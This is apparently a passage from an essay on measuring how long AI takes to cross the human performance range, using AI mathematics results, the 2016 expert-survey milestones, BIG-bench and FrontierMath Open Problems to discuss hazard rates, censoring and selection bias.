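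A calendar factor estimated from mathematics should not be applied to every domain. Mathematical problems can be stated in text, and a computer can check many of the proofs. A model that solves hundreds of these problems may not change the hazard for household robots, which also depend on hands and sensors. It makes more sense to estimate k separately for groups of domains that the same model can attempt, and to record which model completed each crossing.

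### How many problems did the model try?

Announced solutions don't show how often AI fails. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten problems, most of them decades old, from a model called Astra. Willison (2026) noted that the company gave the cost of each result but did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. The commenter on Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it was given. At those rates, ten solutions would take 200 to 1,000 attempts.

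In its next release, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model, a success rate of about 9% (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). If OpenAI had not disclosed the total, the rate could have been anything from 93% (372 of 400) to 0.9% (372 of 40,000) as far as readers could tell.

The success rate also depends on what counts as solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions, about 234, are 6% of the problems posed.

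The best-documented example is a smaller one from December 2025, when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, on all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checking step reduced the 700 answers to 212 that might be correct. Human graders could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. In 50 of the 63, Aletheia had solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one.

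That left 13 real solutions. Eight were already in the mathematical literature, and five seemed to be new, though three of those covered only part of a problem. The success rate on the 700 problems was 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on which answers count as successes. The number of correct answers may be higher, because nobody graded the 488 that Aletheia's checker had rejected.

| Attempt | Problems or statements tried | Broad count of successes | Narrow count of successes |
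|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 | 63 technically correct (9%) | 5 seemingly new (0.7%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, computer-checked proofs | 353 | 9 statements (2.5%) | 4 problems beyond dispute (1.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, at most $300 per problem | 68 | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 (9%) | About 234 fully solved (6%) |

The second and third rows come from Adamczewski and Bloom. The four rates don't measure progress, because the problems and the effort differed. The 68 conjectures in the third row were chosen for difficulty, while Feng and colleagues thought the conjectures Aletheia solved had remained open mainly because they were obscure. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, five times the rate in October.

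Effort can vary even within one release. The October results included 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance using language models' comparisons of pairs. If OpenAI had tried all 500, its success rate was 18% on them and about 8% on the rest. This difference would be weak evidence that important problems are easier, because OpenAI may have worked harder on them. It acknowledged that its best-known result, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure.

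None of these rates is a hazard rate. A 9% success rate describes one round of attempts, and OpenAI's results took about three hours of computing each on average. The number of problems solved in a year also depends on how often people try again and how much the next model improves. The other 3,600 or so problems are best treated as right-censored, with the date, model and amount of computing recorded.

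The label "open" can also be wrong. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list ten Erdős problems that had published solutions although the website did not mark them as solved. Feng and colleagues note that a remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem, so the time from posing to solution is negative.

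Such errors affect any estimate that uses the date when a website changed a problem's status. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems went from open to solved on Bloom's site between January 2024 and August 2025. If about 700 problems were open throughout that period, the rate is more than 9% a year, many times the rate for the famous conjectures on Wikipedia. Part of the difference arises because some of the 111 had been solved years earlier and because the website had drawn attention to forgotten problems. The rest would fit Hisano and Sornette's suspicion that lists of famous conjectures leave out many that people solve fairly quickly once they try.

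## Lists of tasks drawn up before the outcome was known

Someone who compiles a list of domains in 2026 already knows where AI has crossed the human range, and this can influence their choices even if they try to be fair. An *inception cohort* avoids this problem because it is a set of cases that someone listed before anyone knew their outcomes and then followed. Doctors build one by enrolling patients at diagnosis and tracking them all, however their illness develops.

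A compiler of AI data first writes down the tasks, the endpoint for each and the human scores that AI has to match. After that, the compiler can't drop a task because AI did well or badly on it, or change its endpoint. Suppose a compiler listed 100 domains in 2016 that AI had just entered, and AI had crossed 40 of them by 2026. The other 60 stay on the list as right-censored cases, so the share crossed within ten years is 40%. Someone who started looking for crossings in 2026 would find many of the 40 but few of the 60. The same applies to attempts, since OpenAI's 372 mathematical results are hard to interpret without the roughly 4,000 problems that its model tried.

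A list of tasks drawn up before the outcomes were known can still be unrepresentative. Its compiler may have chosen tasks by how hard they looked, and such guesses are often accurate.

### The milestones in the 2016 expert survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and asked when AI would reach 32 "milestones". The paper gives the full wording of each milestone, and most include a human standard. The table shows eight of them, with the researchers' median forecasts and a later verdict.

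| Milestone | Standard | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Better than the best players on new levels | 3 years | No |
| World Series of Poker | Good enough to win | 3.6 years | Yes |
| Folding laundry | As good and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years | No |
| StarCraft II | Beats the best players at least half the time | 6 years | No |
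| Transcribing speech | As good as a typical human, with accents and noise | 7.8 years | Yes |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | Realistic | 11.6 years | Yes |
| Putnam mathematics competition | As good as the best entrants | 33.8 years | No |
| Mathematical research | Routinely finds and proves theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 years | No |

Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 milestones and judged that AI had reached ten. The judgements were partly subjective, and Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

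The survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to. This was meant to separate what AI can do from what companies choose to work on. But outsiders can only see what laboratories have done and published, so Levermore's count is probably too low. For example, the researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds sooner than any other milestone, yet it had not publicly done so after six and a half years. The game may have been unexpectedly hard for AI, or the large laboratories may not have cared about it.

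There seems to be no later count of all 32 milestones, but some of the remaining 22 are easy to settle. Language models can now write a school history essay that would get high marks. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and 24 hours. One system solved nine, and another, GPT-6 Astra on its own, solved seven. A laboratory with such a model could almost certainly match the best undergraduates in the Putnam competition. Adding the essay and Putnam milestones to Levermore's ten gives at least 12 by late 2026. AI has probably also reached the milestones for amateur-level translation and reading text aloud, though confirming this would require tests that follow the survey's wording.

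Mathematical research is a harder case. djbinder calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and most journals would accept a proof of one as important as the Riemann hypothesis. But the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, routinely and without help.

Reaching ten of 32 milestones in six and a half years corresponds to a hazard of 5.8% a year. At that rate, AI would have reached 14 or 15 by the end of 2026. The researchers were more optimistic, with a median forecast of ten years or less for 20 of the 32. Judging how close they were requires checking the rest of the list.

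Even a complete count would not provide crossing times. The survey records whether AI reached one level of skill, but not when it passed a human beginner. That level varies from a novice at a random computer game to the fastest runners in a five-kilometre race. The Atari milestones come closest to covering both ends of the human range. One is to outperform novices on half of the games after 20 minutes of training, and another is to outperform professional testers on all of them. But the conditions differ too much for the time between the two to count as a crossing time. Before the survey, a program trained for hundreds of hours had outperformed the professionals on 47% of the games.

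The choice of tasks is also biased. Grace and colleagues developed their questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, so the list leans towards what interested that field in 2016. It mostly leaves out tasks that AI had already mastered by then, which removes fast crossings. The many short forecasts suggest that the list also favours tasks that looked within reach, which would bias it in the opposite direction.

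Such preferences matter because the researchers had some idea of which tasks would be quick. Levermore measured the error of their forecasts with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always answering 50%. Their forecasts scored 0.21, and 0.31 when Levermore shuffled them among the milestones.

People have followed up with the forecasters more systematically than they have checked whether AI can do the tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 follow-up survey of the original respondents and compares the answers that 49 people gave in both surveys. This comparison shows how opinions changed, but finding out whether a robot can fold laundry requires a separate test. Levermore's count was a one-off blog post, and nobody appears to be responsible for updating it.

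### BIG-bench and BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-bench, published in 2022, is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The roughly 450 researchers who contributed to it aimed for tasks that seemed beyond the models of the time. Human raters attempted many of the tasks, and the project recorded the average rater's score and the best rater's score. Each of these tasks therefore has two human levels, compared with one in the expert survey.

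In the original paper, the best model outscored the average rater on 65% of the tasks. Later that year, another group of researchers picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier model had outscored the average rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. They then asked existing models to write out their reasoning before answering. Google's PaLM outscored the average rater on 10 of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex on 17.

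The models' scores improved because the researchers changed how they asked the questions, without training the models further. AI could therefore already outperform the average rater on these tasks before anyone knew it, so the recorded date of a crossing may depend on when someone tries a better testing method.

A list of finished crossings includes only tasks that AI has passed, while BIG-Bench Hard includes only tasks that AI had not passed when they were selected. If BIG-bench had exactly 100 tasks and AI had passed 65 of them when the collection appeared, a list of finished crossings would contain those 65 and show a success rate of 100%, and a hard subset would contain the other 35 and show a rate of 0%. If AI then passed 17 out of every 23 hard tasks, it would have passed about 26 of the 35. The success rate would then be 74% for the hard subset and 91% for the whole collection.

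The hard subset can also exaggerate how fast AI improves. Test scores contain some random error, so a few tasks will have been labelled hard only because models happened to score low on them. The same models would probably score higher on those tasks in a second test, even if they had not improved.

Developers have since usually reported one average score for the 23 tasks. Across them, the average rater scored 67.7% and the best rater 94.4%. Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, close to the best rater's score. But a model could average 93% by beating the best rater on most tasks and failing badly on two or three. Without a score for each task, nobody can tell when AI finished crossing the human range on each one.

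BIG-bench has no entry dates either, since an average rater is not a beginner. The best of a small group of raters is also not the best human, so the time between passing the two would cover only part of the human range. The collection is also limited to tasks that a computer can present and mostly score as text. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each of the 23 hard tasks with a more difficult one to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard. That keeps the test useful to developers, but anyone who wants crossing times would do better to run old and new models on every task in the full collection.

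### FrontierMath's open problems

The research group Epoch AI maintains a set of unsolved mathematical problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. The pilot version, announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, came out in January 2026, and the set grew to 50 problems in July. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), one purpose of the set is to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

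Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board decides which are important enough. For the lowest of the four tiers, the problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A computer program must also be able to check a solution. One problem is to find polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose normalized Mahler measure is above 0.97, a threshold that leaves little room for argument about whether the problem has been solved. The record is 0.954, according to Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure*, and the problem was still unsolved in August 2026.

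AI had solved at most one of the FrontierMath Open Problems by 1 May 2026, according to the outcome of the Metaculus forecasting question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*. By October at least four of the problems were labelled solved, all with some contribution from AI. Two of the solutions were not in the form Epoch had asked for.

The goal of Epoch AI's problem *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* is to prove that certain numbers are irrational, using a method from 1979. There are five target numbers, including ζ(5), the sum of 1/n⁵ over all positive whole numbers n. Someone used a different method to prove that ζ(5) is irrational, and Epoch marked the problem as solved. OpenAI later did the same for Catalan's constant, another of the five. Anyone compiling the data could therefore record one crossing, two out of five, or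 none.

The second is in Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. The task is to find an election in which no committee belongs to the "core", the set of committees that meet a certain standard of fairness to groups of voters. Becker, Greger and Peters proved in a long session with GPT-6 Astra that no such election exists. The task was impossible as stated, but Epoch counts it as solved because the mathematical question now has an answer. That is reasonable, though it changes the endpoint from passing the checking program to settling the question.

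Epoch AI at first credited AI only with solutions it had found entirely on its own. In August 2026 it therefore marked a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃ as solved by humans, although one of the people involved said that the human and AI reasoning could not be sharply separated. In September Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" and applied it to several earlier solutions. Comparing the number of AI solutions before and after the change would require applying the same rule to both periods.

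Changes to the list are a more serious problem for an inception cohort. Epoch removed at least five problems in 2026, and AI had already solved two of them. One, a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, was the problem in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch later decided that it had not been notable enough to include. Epoch removed the other because a solution would not merit publication on its own.

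Both decisions may be correct, but they came after AI had succeeded. AI solved four of the 50 problems, or 8%. Restoring the two removed solutions makes it six of 52, or 12%. Epoch also removed a problem because it had come to doubt that a counterexample small enough to check exists. That removal raises the share, since AI would probably never have solved the problem. For a follow-up study, it would be better to keep all the original problems and mark the questionable ones, so that readers can see the results with and without them.

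The need for checkable answers favours problems that ask for a specific object, mostly in combinatorics and number theory. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the editorial board comments that such problems may suit AI particularly well. On the other hand, Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the kind requested. These would make AI look slow to an analyst who assumed that every problem could eventually be solved.

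The list can show how long AI takes to solve open problems after they are listed, but not how long it takes to cross the human range, because open problems have no beginner level. Epoch updates the list and runs each new leading model four times on every problem, but in June 2026 it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, so the site no longer shows how often AI has tried.

The 68 Erdős conjectures are closer to an inception cohort, because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and report results for every one. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, within 72 hours and the $300 budget. The project's website also lists solutions from anyone else, with or without AI, separately from the official attempts. The separation is useful because many of the solutions by late October came from a single OpenAI release outside the official attempts.

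Even here, the number of cases is slightly misleading, because three of the 68 conjectures are about the same question, which is how many colours it takes to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. There is one conjecture for each candidate answer, so a proof of the right answer would settle all three. Bloom picked difficult conjectures, so they are also a poor guide to the Erdős problems as a whole. Epoch updates the list of solutions by hand, so a conjecture with no listed solution can be taken as unsolved only up to the date of the last update.

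### A better record for each domain

None of these lists has everything needed to estimate crossing times. A better dataset would have one record per domain, and compilers would fill in most of the fields before the outcome was known. The table describes the fields and shows example entries for two milestones from the 2016 survey. The dates come from the poker and StarCraft histories by Ellis and Korzekwa and from Levermore's verdicts.

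| Field | What to record | Poker | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | Why the domain is on the list | All 32 milestones in the 2016 survey | All 32 milestones in the 2016 survey |
| Endpoint | The human level and the test conditions | Good enough to win the World Series of Poker | Beats the best StarCraft II players at least half the time |
| Entry date | Earliest and latest possible dates | 1997 or earlier, in Limit Hold 'Em | About 1998, in the original StarCraft |
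| Exit date | Earliest and latest possible dates | Between 2017 and February 2023, probably 2019 | After February 2023, if ever |
| Last date checked | When someone last compared AI with the endpoint | February 2023 | February 2023 |
| Status | One of the five states, from crossed to never attempted | Crossed | In progress |
| Reason for stopping | Why work or testing ended | Does not apply | DeepMind gave no public reason; other groups continue |
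| Effort | Teams, money or computing, by year if possible | Unknown | One large company project, then smaller ones |

Analysts can easily overlook the date a task was last checked. As of 2026, StarCraft has been in progress for about 28 years, but Levermore's verdict covers only the first 24 or 25. The language models that played StarCraft in 2026 faced no human opponents, so those games do not extend that period. Until someone tests AI against the best players again, analysts should treat the crossing time as "more than 24 years".

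AI has finished crossing the human range in poker, but the 1997 program was already better than average, and the record doesn't show when AI passed a beginner. The crossing therefore took at least 20 years and could have taken much longer. The finished poker crossing adds about as much information to the likelihood as the unfinished StarCraft one, because both give only a minimum duration. Finding the date of an early program that lost to beginners would improve the poker record more than dating AI's exit from the human range more precisely.

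Both records also combine different versions of a game. If the compiler treats StarCraft II as a separate domain, AI cannot have entered it before the game came out in 2010, and the recorded time is 12 years shorter. The inclusion rule should specify in advance whether versions of a game count as separate domains.

Effort is often the hardest field to fill in, but even a rough figure helps. In First Proof's October test, the system that solved nine problems cost $1,888 to run, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. If a record mentioned only the nine, readers might conclude that anyone with access to Astra could expect the same result. Effort can also help explain a long crossing, since ten years of work by a large company is stronger evidence that a domain is hard than ten years of occasional student projects.

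### Waiting for results

A cohort started in December 2026 cannot contain a 20-year crossing until 2046. By then people may have lost interest in the question, and those who maintained the list may have moved on. If crossings take 30 years on average and the hazard is constant, AI will have crossed only 15% of the domains after five years.

That small share would still be useful, because if the average were ten years instead of 30, AI would have crossed 39% of the domains by then. With 100 unrelated domains, chance would be unlikely to hide the difference.

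Analysts can shorten the wait by using old lists. The 2016 survey is ten years old, and they could test all 32 of its milestones now. Calls for competitions are another source, since they describe the task and often the standard before anyone has entered. For example, the goal of the Angry Birds competition at IJCAI, a major AI conference, was to beat the best human players. Analysts could collect every competition the conference announced in a given period and find out how each turned out, including those nobody won.

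Erdős's problems are an older list of this kind, but rebuilding a cohort from them requires the dates of the proofs, because Bloom's website recorded some solutions years after they were proved.

An old list prevents selection effects only if the compiler uses all of it. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues plotted 18 of the 32 milestones on their main chart, choosing those they could accurately describe with a short label. By Levermore's count, AI had reached three of these 18 (17%) by February 2023, and seven of the 14 left off the chart (50%). If short labels had nothing to do with progress, chance would produce a gap this large in this direction about one time in twenty, so the difference may be real. Milestones with short labels included many games and physical tasks, on which AI did worse, while several about answering questions needed a longer description. A compiler who used only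 the chart would have concluded that AI was progressing about half as fast as the full list shows, even though Grace and colleagues drew the chart years before anyone knew the results.

The lists also need to be chosen by a rule, because people remember surveys and competitions that turned out to be interesting, and a compiler in 2026 knows which ones those are. Taking every expert survey from a certain period, or every competition at a certain conference, would be safer than picking a few well-known examples. Two people could then independently judge each outcome against the original wording, because a phrase such as "as well as a typical human" is easier to stretch once one knows what AI can do. The analyst still has to correct for left truncation.
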